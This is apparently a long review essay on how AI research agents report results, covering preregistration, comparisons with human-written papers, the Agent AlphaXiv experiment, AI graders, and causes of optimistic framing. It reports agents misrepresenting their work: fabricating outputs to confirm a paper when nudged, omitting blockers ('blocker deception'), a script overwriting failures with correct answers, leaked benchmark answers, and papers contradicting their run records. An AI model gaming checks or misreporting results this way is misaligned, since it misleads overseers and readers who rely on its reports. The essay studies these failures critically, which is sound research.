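Machine learning has little tradition of preregistration. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues did not require it as of October 2025. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which proposes publicly preregistering AI-generated hypotheses, points out that other fields have resisted preregistration partly because it makes extra work for researchers. AI research systems would mostly avoid that extra work, since many of them already write a plan and would only have to freeze it.

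The need for reporting checklists is also greater for AI-written papers. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) is about studies in which AI agents are the subjects, but its argument applies here too. When running another version of an experiment costs almost nothing, cost no longer limits how many versions someone can try before reporting one.

Quick experiments also create a loophole. If a run takes five minutes, a system can try the experiment first and register the "plan" afterwards, and the timestamp won't reveal it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a solution for studies that use a language model as an instrument, for example to label texts. The researcher fixes the procedure on current models, lists which future models would qualify, and runs the final analysis on the first of these to come out, which nobody could have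 tried in advance. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one setting that would have produced the desired answer, so the protection came from giving up the chance to search for that setting, not from newer models being harder to exploit. For studies that train their own small models, fresh test data that the system can't reach until it has registered its plan could serve the same purpose.

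The best example so far of preregistered research run by an AI agent is Zhaohe Dong's set of studies measuring AI auditors, published in November 2026. Every study that called a language model had its hypotheses and stopping rules fixed beforehand, and later departures from the plan were recorded as numbered amendments. The paper reports that five hypotheses failed under their own rules. It also names two analyses that were not registered and labels other unplanned results as post hoc or exploratory, sometimes next to the number itself.

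The rules sometimes made the conclusions less tidy. One question was whether an auditor that read the same program repeatedly would eventually stop finding new faults. Under the plan, the curve counted as flat if the last reading added less than one percentage point. The eighth and last reading added 1.93 points, so the paper reports diminishing returns and does not claim that the auditor had reached its limit. Without the threshold, it would have been easy to mistake the slowdown for a plateau.

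A model from a different company, with access to the raw records, also reviewed every report over 3 to 21 rounds, and the reviews are public. This is one programme by one researcher, in a setup built around careful auditing, so it can't show how AI research systems behave when nobody asks them to preregister. But it does show that an agent can carry out a long series of studies in which failed hypotheses stay in the paper and a grader has a dated plan to check them against.

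## Comparison with papers written by people

A checklist score of six out of eight is hard to judge without knowing how papers written by people would score. People also leave out failed experiments, report single runs and overclaim, so a fault that is common in AI-written papers may be just as common in papers written by people. Several studies now compare the two, but in most of them the papers also differ in ways other than who wrote them.

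### What a fair comparison needs

The AI-written and human-written papers should come from the same field, period and type of venue. The period matters because human reporting habits can change quickly. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 36.4% of papers in graph machine learning, where models learn from networks such as molecules or social contacts, reported standard deviations in 2017, and that roughly 80% have done so since 2022. An AI research system that reported them in 60% of its papers would be above the 2017 human rate but below the recent one.

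The AI-written and human-written papers being compared should have gone through the same selection process, because selection can strongly affect how many papers report positive results. In psychology, for example, some journals publish Registered Reports, which they guarantee to publish whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a study by Scheel and colleagues that found positive results in 96% of 152 standard papers but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

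The earlier formula for the share of negative papers gives a rough idea of what this implies. Let $q$ be the negative share of standard papers (4%) and $f$ the share of hypotheses that fail. If the Registered Reports show the true failure rate, $f$ is 56%, and

$$\frac{r_-}{r_+} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1-f}{f} = \frac{0.04}{0.96} \times \frac{0.44}{0.56} \approx 0.03$$

A failed hypothesis would then be about one thirtieth as likely as a supported one to have its result reported in a standard paper. The true ratio may be less extreme, since Registered Reports could attract riskier hypotheses. But a comparison between everything an AI system wrote and what people chose to publish would still mostly measure the effect of that choice.

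Graders should not know who wrote each paper, and removing the authors' names may not be enough, because anyone who had seen a few AI-written papers could guess which ones they were. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, where agents worked on the same questions as two human teams, the agent's Personas paper had no figures in its main text and cited 16 works, while the human paper had 15 figures and 52 references. Both agent papers ran onto a tenth page, over the NeurIPS limit of nine.

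The result also shouldn't depend on one grader's taste. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed about the order 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method probably understates agreement a little, because it mixes different people's scores. Even so, a comparison needs several graders per paper. Preferably, they should also answer factual questions, such as whether the paper gives the number of seeds, because these leave less room for taste.

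Finally, graders need the same access to the records behind AI-written and human-written papers. AI research systems often leave fairly full records of their runs, while people may publish no code. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and found both code and data for only seven. They reproduced six of those at least partly, compared with five of the 15 for which they had only the data. Sharing has probably improved since then. But if graders read the logs of AI-written papers and only the manuscripts of human-written ones, they will find more faults in the AI-written papers even if the two sets are equally flawed.

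The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends that tests of complete research systems report the starting resources, tools, time, computing and retries. The same information would be useful in papers written by people, though few research teams could say how many times they retried an experiment.

### How often people report failures and error bars

Many authors report less than conference rules call for. NeurIPS (2026) now lets authors label a main-track submission as a negative-results paper if its main contribution is "understanding a negative result", so a bare report that a method failed would probably not qualify. The NeurIPS checklist calls for error bars or other information about statistical significance.

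*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) states in its checklist that it has no error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, but that its experiments used several seeds. It reports each method's average over three seeds, along with its best result. The authors could have calculated a standard deviation from these runs, but they didn't report one, so readers can't tell how much the runs differed. This seems to be common. According to *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025), running several seeds has become a convention, but many recent papers report only the average.

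The 80% figure for graph machine learning is the most recent count, but its criterion is fairly generous. A paper qualifies if more than 30% of its results come with a standard deviation, so it could omit the standard deviation from most of them. The figure also covers only one subfield, and the rate may be lower where a single training run costs thousands of dollars.

Counts of negative results are also limited to particular subfields. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations that describe fluids. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* summarises the review as finding that 93% of 82 papers claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. At most 7% of the papers could therefore have reported equal or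 worse performance. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers had left negative results unpublished or reported them as positive.

These counts depend on the definition of a negative result. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) defines a result as negative if a method does not predict significantly better than existing ones. If the pruning project had used hundreds of seeds and found a significant gain of 0.3 points, the result would be positive by that definition but negative if judged against the one-point gain in the plan. Applying one definition to human papers and the other to AI-written ones could therefore produce different counts from identical results.

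Karl and colleagues suggest that reviewers first judge a version of the paper with the idea and the experimental design but no results, which authors would add later. Papers that passed the first stage would form a human comparison group much like the Registered Reports in psychology. Machine learning has no sizeable group of this kind because preregistration has not become common in the field.

### The 936 agent-written studies

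The largest collection of AI-written papers with a human comparison comes from Agent AlphaXiv, an experiment led by alphaXiv, a company that runs a platform for discussing scientific papers. The Hebrew article *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* (Avi Blizovsky, 2026) reports that the experiment ran for 12 weeks from mid-August 2026, and that 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies. Their topics included machine learning, solar physics and checks of medical research. Each study came with code, raw data and a record linking every number in the paper to an experimental output.

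Maier adds that the experiment grew from one laboratory to five, then 35. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Much of the work was machine learning, since most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

According to Maier, 22.6% of the agents' 936 studies (about 212) reported support for their main hypothesis, while 93% of the fluid papers claimed success. However, people had chosen which of their fluid studies to write up, whereas the agents posted theirs to a server built for them. The 44% for Registered Reports is therefore a better human comparison, although it comes from psychology.

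According to Maier, the organisers had also changed the incentives so that negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents then cited them just as often. This is a good policy, but it makes 22.6% a poor guide to what the same agents would write for an ordinary conference. To measure the policy's effect, someone would have to give a second group of agents the same topics and credit only positive results.

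A low success rate can also come from weak ideas or broken experiments. Maier describes a case in which agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when a program sends too many requests, and interpreted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

The agents were much better at getting their numbers right than at interpreting them. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected something they had claimed before the study came out, making 32 corrections in total. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. But Maier reports that 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results (about 375 abstracts, or 40% of all the studies) treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect, a claim that needs something like an equivalence test.

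People make this mistake too. A count of it in human papers on the same topics would show whether agents make it more often.

### What the agents' own journal caught

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as editor and referees. Maier reports that the journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, and its text-only referees were not very reliable. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, where the limitation was disclosed. Sixteen pairs are too few to show that the referees could tell broken drafts from corrected ones. If the same referees flagged the overclaiming, the claims in some of the flagged submissions may already have been qualified.

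Many of the objections were serious, though. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data to find out which ones mattered. According to Maier, major criticisms overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120.

Reading the code also revealed problems. When the journal ran out of credits and the referees could not work, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. One script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Maier reports that without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer significant.

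### The blinded comparison with human preprints

The organisers also compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models rated the full texts on a ten-point scale, without information about the authors. Maier gives these differences:

| Quality | Agents' average minus people's |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
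| Reproducibility detail | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Claim calibration is how well the strength of a paper's claims matches its evidence, so the first row suggests that agents overclaim less than people. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) likewise reports that the agents' research was more rigorous. The design is better than most because the papers come from the same period, the human ones are preprints and so have not all passed peer review, and the judges did not see the authors' names.

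The judges are a weak point because they read only the text and may not judge even that well. Maier reports that all 21 text-only judge configurations the organisers tested failed a simple check involving text with its words scrambled. A judge with that weakness may respond more to vocabulary, such as "confidence interval" and "limitation", than to the argument. If agents use those words more often than people do, they would score higher on calibration whether or not their claims were sound.

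Bao and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about AI judges. They had scientists and AI judges rate the same research ideas, which were based on the scientists' own papers. The correlation between the AI and human ratings never exceeded 0.35, and the AI judges scored most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale. Judging an idea is different from judging a finished paper, and the models they used are no longer the strongest. Still, using two Gemini models doesn't help much if both tend to rate the same things highly.

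The more serious problem is that, according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replicating earlier work. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly but not significantly below the human ones. The average therefore depends on how many of the first laboratory's papers were in the sample. For example, if half the papers came from a laboratory that led by two points and the other half were level with the human papers, the average lead would be one point, even though neither half led by that amount.

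This breakdown covers only the overall score, so the other laboratories could still have scored higher on calibration and lower on novelty. It also doesn't show that they matched people, and concluding that they did would repeat the mistake in the agents' own abstracts.

Good calibration is probably easier in a replication, because somebody else has already chosen the claim and the paper only has to state whether it held up. An author who proposes a new method has to decide how much to claim and has a reason to claim a lot. Comparing agents' replications with people's papers on new methods would therefore partly measure the difference between these types of paper. Comparing the first laboratory's papers with human replications would be a better test.

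The +2.08 is hard to reconcile with the 68% of null abstracts that claimed too much. People may overclaim even more, or the first laboratory's papers may have been much better than the rest. The judges may also have accepted "no effect" as a modest enough conclusion. A human statistician could check these explanations by reading fifty randomly chosen papers from each side.

### Accepted papers as the yardstick

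Another of the organisers' comparisons, on continual learning, shows the effect of the filter. Continual learning is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Maier reports that 76% of 166 human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of 125 agent studies. All the human papers had been accepted at major conferences, where beating the baseline helps a paper get in.

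The filter may not explain the whole gap. If the conferences accepted 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, and none of the rejected papers had a winning fix, about 24% of all submissions would have one, still twice the agents' share. Including human projects that were never submitted would lower the figure further, and weak baselines may have inflated the number of human wins. The agents may well have been worse at inventing methods, but that is separate from whether they reported their results honestly.

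### When the grader rewards an admitted failure

Zhang and colleagues also compared AI-written papers with papers written by people. They ran the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the text-only reviewer from their ResearchArena experiments, on 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2025. This reviewer gives a score but no decision, so they read each review and judged whether it amounted to an acceptance.

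| Papers | Average score | Reviews that amounted to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, accepted | 5.59 | 76% |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% |
| ICLR, rejected | 5.34 | 52% |
| FARS | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% |

Claude Code's papers have an average score between those of the accepted and the rejected human papers, but they do worse than the rejected ones on acceptances. The average is the less useful measure because, with 39 papers, its 95% interval runs from about 5.2 to 5.7, which includes both human averages.

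The reviewer's scores for accepted and rejected human papers differ by only 0.25 points, while the scores from ICLR's human reviewers differ by 1.52. This comparison slightly favors the human reviewers, because the conference used their scores when deciding what to accept. Still, a reviewer that gives rejected papers nearly the same score as accepted ones can't show that an agent has reached the human standard.

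AI reviewers also differ from human reviewers in what they reward. Zhang and colleagues observed that both the text-only reviewer and their record-checked AI reviewers gave papers credit for honesty about negative results. They write that human reviewers would not count this as a strength, but they did not test this by having people score the same papers. Other evidence is mixed. People reviewing FARS papers rewarded a well-supported failure when their instructions told them to, and the two AI reviewers in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* gave slightly lower scores to the negative papers.

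A grader's mild preference for or against reported negative results could decide a comparison between agents' papers and human ones. Suppose a grader adds half a point for an openly reported negative result, and 70% of the agents' papers report one but only 10% of the human papers do. This preference alone would give the agents' papers an average advantage of 0.3 points, which is more than the gap between accepted and rejected ICLR papers on the Stanford reviewer's scale. If the grader deducted half a point instead, the human papers would get the same advantage.

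Giving credit for honesty is reasonable, and the earlier argument for marking the study and the report separately applies here too. Researchers can also reduce the effect of the grader's taste by matching papers on their outcome. They could compare human-written papers from a workshop on negative results, such as ICBINB, with AI-written papers that also report a failure. Any bonus or penalty for negative results would then apply equally to both.

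### Fewer null claims after ChatGPT

To see whether AI has made papers less likely to report null results, Bao and colleagues studied 38,863,847 papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They trained a classifier to recognise null claims, meaning statements of no effect, no relationship or no difference, and applied it to every sentence of every abstract. They tracked the share of papers whose abstracts contained no null claims.

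Over the whole period, that share averaged 74% in medicine and 77% in social science. It had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which Bao and colleagues think may be due to preregistration and other reforms. After the release it rose sharply in both fields, and more in medicine, where researchers use AI more. Bao and colleagues conclude that language models suppress null claims.

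The timing fits the AI explanation, but the analysis has no comparison group of papers free of AI influence. Other things changed in the same years, including the amount of pandemic research, which could have a large effect in medicine. The larger rise in medicine is some evidence for the AI explanation, but two fields are too few to establish a pattern.

Bao and colleagues could not separate abstracts written with a language model's help from those written without it. Their AI detector finds papers that use AI as a method or study it as a topic, but they acknowledge that it misses people who use AI as a writing tool without saying so, whose abstracts would matter most for this comparison.

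A change in wording could also look like a change in findings. The classifier relies on words such as "no" and "not significant" to recognise null claims like "The drug had no effect on blood pressure". "Blood pressure remained stable" can describe the same result without those words. If language models use the second phrasing more often, the classifier would detect fewer null claims even if papers reported just as many null results. The classifier was 99.5% accurate in cross-validation, but on example sentences generated by another language model, so it may do worse on real abstracts. Null results that appear only in the body of a paper are also not counted.

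Bao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which losing null results greatly reduced what a field learned. They assumed that AI suppresses null results, so the simulation illustrates the possible harm but is not further evidence of suppression.

The analysis provides very little evidence about machine learning, because it includes no set of machine learning papers and its classifier would not suit them well. In another part of the study, where scientists rated AI-generated ideas, Bao and colleagues left out the preprint server that most machine learning researchers use. They did so because 73% of its papers are in computing, mathematics and related fields, where much of the work does not follow classical hypothesis testing. Machine learning researchers typically write that a failed method "does not outperform the baseline", and a classifier trained on statements of no effect could easily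 miss that. Negative results may also have had little room to decline in subfields where nearly every paper already claimed success before ChatGPT.

The 39 million papers are also mostly the work of people, some with help from AI, who had to decide what to submit and get it past reviewers. The Agent AlphaXiv agents did the research themselves and received equal credit for failures, and 59% of their abstracts reported null results. AI could therefore make null results rarer in journals but common on servers like Agent AlphaXiv.

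Adapting the analysis to machine learning would require a classifier trained on real sentences about failing to beat a baseline, as well as abstracts labelled by whether a language model wrote them. Collections such as ResearchArena and FARS already provide AI-written abstracts, and preprints from before November 2022 could provide human-written ones, although the two sets would then come from different periods.

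## Why AI-written papers are framed as they are

In 2024, The AI Scientist described a worse score as a 3.3% improvement, while in 2026 the agents of Agent AlphaXiv reported null results in 59% of their abstracts. There are at least four possible explanations for why language models make failed experiments look successful in some papers and not in others. The bad abstract for the invented pruning project, which reported a gain of 1.5 points when the averages differed by 0.3, can illustrate them.

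A model might write that abstract because most of the abstracts it learned from report a gain. If imitation is the cause, the model should write this way even before anyone trains it on human preferences.

A model might also learn to present results optimistically later, when developers train it on people's ratings of its answers, because raters may like good news. If so, it should be more optimistic after that training than before, and even more so when it can tell what the reader hopes to hear.

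Another possible cause of this framing is the research system around the model. The instructions may ask for a successful new method, and the automated reviewer may give higher scores to papers that report one. If so, the same model with the same results should write a different abstract when the instructions or the reviewer change.

Finally, the model may never have detected that pruning failed. If so, its answers to direct questions should repeat the paper's mistake, and telling it to be candid should make little difference.

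### Imitating a literature of successes

The best evidence for imitation comes from an experiment on research ideas. Bao and colleagues used a language model to extract the research puzzle, background and hypotheses from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then gave 26 language models only the puzzle and background and asked for hypotheses. The 26 included five reasoning models and two "deep research" systems that could search the web. A classifier counted the null hypotheses, such as a prediction that a drug has no effect.

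Bao and colleagues found that people rarely proposed null hypotheses and that every model proposed them even less often. Web search didn't fix this. Their abstract's claim that no model proposes null hypotheses spontaneously is slightly stronger than their result.

They suggest the file drawer problem as the simplest explanation, since patterns that are rare in the training data become even rarer in what a model writes. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training data, so it can't separate imitation from training on approval. The comparison with humans is also imperfect because the human authors' hypotheses came from finished papers. Unlike the models, which had no results to look at, some of these authors may have decided that they expected no difference only after finding none.

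Proposing a null hypothesis is different from reporting that a hypothesis failed. The pruning project started from an optimistic hypothesis, as most papers on new methods do, but its abstract could still have been honest. The experiment also left out machine learning's main preprint server.

If models had absorbed the literature's optimism, they might also judge hypotheses too favourably. In October 2026, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*) tested something close to this with 96,000 biological hypotheses, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, a model received up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true, so a model that always answered 50% would get a Brier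 score (the average squared error of its probabilities) of 0.25.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the true one more likely about three times in four. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, mainly because their probabilities were too low. On average, they raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after refuting ones and changed them little after inconclusive ones, although the changes were larger than the results justified.

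If the models were simply imitating a literature that favors positive results, their estimates should have been too high, so the low estimates are evidence against simple imitation. They may partly reflect the fact that most drugs have little effect on most genes, but telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly. The test also used tidy summaries of single results and had the models estimate probabilities rather than write abstracts. A model could assign a low probability to a hypothesis and still follow the conventions of a successful paper when writing about it.

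### Why many negative results do not rule out imitation

Imitation of the published literature can't fully explain how models frame their results. If it did, models trained on much the same literature would write few negative papers in any research system. But Agent AlphaXiv's agents wrote hundreds of them. FARS has a rule that allows papers on failed hypotheses, and in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents gave up marketable claims in favour of negative results.

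Presenting failures as successes could still be a strong default that instructions partly override. Suppose hypotheses fail in 75% of a system's projects, and every project becomes a paper. If the model reports 40% of these failures as failures and the rest as successes, 30% of its papers will be negative. That is several times the share in the human papers on fluids (at most 7%), even though the model presents most of its failures as successes. If new instructions raised the share of failures reported as such to 90%, 67.5% of the papers would be negative, and a reader of those papers would see no sign of the earlier default.

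Models may also imitate more than one kind of paper. A prompt that mentions negative results, for example, may lead a model to copy workshop papers about failures. The most common fault in the Agent AlphaXiv abstracts is treating a null result as proof of no effect, and models could have learned even that from people.

### Training on approval

The approval explanation has the least evidence. Trehan and Chopra suggested that preference training contributed to their agents' optimism, but their four projects, which used commercial models, could not test this.

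The closest test comes from *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), in which Claude Code and Codex worked with the data and code of published studies. In one condition, the agents also had the original paper and a prompt that nudged them towards confirming its findings. Without the nudge, both agents correctly recognised when an analysis could not be completed, but with it they instead made up plausible outputs, using numbers from the paper to fill the gaps.

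This looks like an attempt to please, but it doesn't show that preference training was responsible. The prompt pushed for a particular answer, and a model without such training might also have gone along with it. With the nudge, the agents' overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex. This isn't clear evidence of better work, because an agent that works towards the published result will often match it.

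Igoe and colleagues cite earlier research in which preference training tended to make models overconfident. That research mostly concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, and doesn't show that the model will overrate a hypothesis. A proper test would compare the same model before and after preference training.

### Failures that the model never registers

A model can't report a failure it hasn't recognised. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks required following a procedure, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, and others required testing hypotheses, such as working out which metals were dissolved in a simulated solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B,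 which are well behind current models.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the reasoning steps in a sample of these runs. The sample covered 619 tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made untested claims in 53%. They revised a belief because of contradictory evidence in 26%. In a check of 25 runs, the model's labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time.

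These figures support only limited conclusions. In a long run, an agent can easily ignore evidence "at least once" even if it rarely overlooks a result. An agent that overlooked one result in twenty at random would overlook at least one in 68% of runs with 22 results. The 26% is a share of all the sampled tasks, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't measure how often agents respond to contradiction. Agents also ignored evidence most often (82%) in tasks that required following a procedure, where overlooking an intermediate result may do little harm, and less often (60%) in tasks that required testing hypotheses.

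*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the different things that ignoring evidence can mean. Agents experimented on artificial gene networks that each had one hidden fault, named the fault and then chose a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty networks to health but identified only 55% of their faults. In sessions where evidence could separate the true fault from a rival explanation, agents came across such evidence 91% of the time, but they named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they saw it.

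The researchers then gave seven models the same fixed records of earlier experiments. When the prompt listed the results to expect from each candidate fault, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time, even when the decisive result was deep in a long log. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, they were right 51% to 74% of the time. The models could find and read the decisive result, but often failed to work out what it meant for each candidate fault.

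The models did even worse when a result could not distinguish between the two candidate faults. In 43 cases, the values predicted for the two faults differed by less than the measurement noise. The models recognised that the result was uninformative in only 30% to 53% of their answers, depending on the model, and usually chose the fault whose predicted value was closer to the result.

An agent can also notice a problem and carry on regardless. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, edited biological datasets so that the evidence for the correct answer was missing or pointed to a different answer. In one run, the agent wrote that the gene PECAM1 was not in the dataset and then gave PECAM1 as its answer. On 18 questions, agents running on Claude models answered correctly 95% of the time with the original data, but only 41% of the time did they also respond properly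 to both kinds of edit.

When Zhang and Li hid the names of the genes in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Apparently, when the names were visible, some runs relied on prior knowledge of the genes over the data. This is arguably also imitation of the literature, but of its findings rather than its optimistic tone. A research system that did this could record a problem in its log and then ignore it in the paper.

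What a model notices may also depend on its instructions. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that only had to plan never explicitly revised a belief in light of the evidence, but agents did so when a protocol made them record how strongly they believed each hypothesis and link every change to a piece of evidence. Similarly, the main agents in the shadow evaluations caught their subagents' misreports after being told to double-check the subagents' reports. Better instructions can therefore reduce some failures of recognition, which makes it harder to tell the two explanations apart.

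### What the system asks for and rewards

Instructions can affect whether a model discloses problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests of whether they mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

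OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the behaviour "blocker deception", which implies that the model omitted an obstacle it had detected. But an instruction to report obstacles may also make a model check for them, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model was already detecting them. The result also comes from coding work, and the effect on research papers could be larger or smaller.

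Comparisons between research systems also suggest that what agents are asked to do affects how they frame their results. The AI Scientist and Jr. AI Scientist searched for improvements and presented weak results as gains, while Agent AlphaXiv and Fujimura encouraged agents to report failures, and those agents wrote openly negative papers. But those agents also used newer models and worked on different topics, so the encouragement may not fully explain the difference.

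Instructions also can't explain why agents with the same guidelines behave so differently. In ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues found that 5% of Codex's papers and 77% of Kimi Code's contradicted the run record. The two agents differ in both model and software, but with a gap that large, a sentence about honesty in the guidelines probably won't work equally well for every agent.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better software around a model can't by itself fix the model's scientific reasoning. In their analysis of task success, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of agent software for 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose ways of connecting a model to its tools, and neither changed what counted as a good result. They also measured only whether agents completed the tasks and didn't check whether agents reported their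 results honestly. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence that instructions such as "a failed hypothesis earns full credit" have little effect.

Automated reviewers can also reward unsupported results. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research system that blocks numbers it can't trace to a measurement. With this check turned off, more papers appeared acceptable, but several of the accepted ones contained values missing from the measurement records. A developer who kept whichever settings earned the best reviews would therefore turn the check off.

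### The case for trying to refute every claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, showed how easily an agent's instructions can determine its conclusion. They gave two agents the same US health survey data and told both to use defensible methods. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. The first found that each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower), and the second found no significant link.

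Fa and Culjak argue that agents have made it easy to search for a favourable analysis and just as easy to try to refute a claim, so researchers have less excuse for leaving out attempts at refutation. They propose a falsification-first standard, under which researchers report the best attempts to refute each claim and reviewers use agents to make further attempts.

For the pruning project, one such attempt would be to drop a random 10% of the training examples. If that helped as much as dropping the examples with the highest loss, mislabelled examples would probably not be the explanation. The standard is easier to apply in machine learning than in the medical research that Fa and Culjak mainly discuss, because the agent can run a new experiment instead of reanalysing old data. It would also prompt agents to ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, which they don't reliably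 do by themselves. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that people also need training before they ask this routinely.

The vitamin D experiment also suggests an objection, because the agent that was supposed to find nothing succeeded too. An agent that earns credit for refuting claims could use a small sample or a noisy measure to "refute" a true one. The standard might then replace a bias towards positive results with a bias towards null results.

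The second agent's analysis was less precise than the first's and could not rule out the link that the first one found, although Fa and Culjak present the two conclusions as conflicting. The second agent gave its estimate per 1 nmol/L, with an interval from −0.0050 to 0.0060. Per 10 nmol/L, that is −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The first agent wasn't necessarily right, though, since it had also been told what to find.

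The objection is a good reason to hold refutations to the same standard as claims, but not to give up on them. An attempted refutation should count only if its confidence interval excludes the claimed effect, and the agent should commit to the design before seeing the results.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Most agents in these studies produced the results they reported, so any of the four causes could explain a flattering paper. A better experiment would hold the results constant and vary only how models write them up.

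A study of this framing could start with about 100 run records from machine learning projects, such as those Tang and colleagues published for FARS, each with a stated hypothesis and success criterion. Researchers would edit each record to create versions in which the hypothesis succeeded, failed, remained unresolved or never got a fair test because the program crashed. They could model the edits on Zhang and Li's work but would need to avoid leaving traces, since one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered an edit from a file name inside a compressed file. Giving the methods invented names would help prevent models from recalling the original results.

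Each model would write an abstract and a conclusion from the record. A separate copy would answer a direct question about whether the result met the criterion. The copies need to be separate because the question might prompt a more honest abstract.

| Explanation | What to vary | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Train copies of a model on papers with more or fewer negative results, before any preference training | Optimistic abstracts from the start, and fewer after training on negative results |
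| Approval | Use the same model before and after preference training, and tell it that the hypothesis is the reader's own or a rival's | More optimism after the training, especially about the reader's own idea |
| Instructions and reviewer | Ask for a successful method or give failures equal credit, and reward revisions that please a text-only or a record-checked reviewer | The same model writes different abstracts from the same record |
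| Failure to register | Include or leave out a plain statement of the outcome | Wrong answers to the direct question, and accurate abstracts once the statement is there |

The direct question helps distinguish between models that are equally misleading for different reasons. Suppose two models each write 100 abstracts about failed hypotheses and report the failure in 45 of them. When asked directly, the first model identifies 90 of the failures and the second identifies only 50. If each model identified all the failures it reported, the first reported half of the failures it identified and the second reported 90%. The first needs different training, instructions or rewards, while the second mainly needs help interpreting results.

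Detecting a rise in honest abstracts from 50% to 70% with 80% power would take about 90 records per condition if each condition used separate records. It would usually take fewer if the same model wrote up the same records under both conditions. The experiment would not require repeating the original training runs, so it should take fairly little compute.

Grading would need more care. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that most evidence of unreliable agent reports comes from expert review or a single AI judge, with little checking of individual claims. Here, people who don't know which condition an abstract came from could check each claim in a sample of abstracts against the record, and two different AI judges could grade the rest. Graders should also mark an error when an abstract treats an unresolved result as proof of no effect. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score for candour by calling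 every disappointing result a failure.

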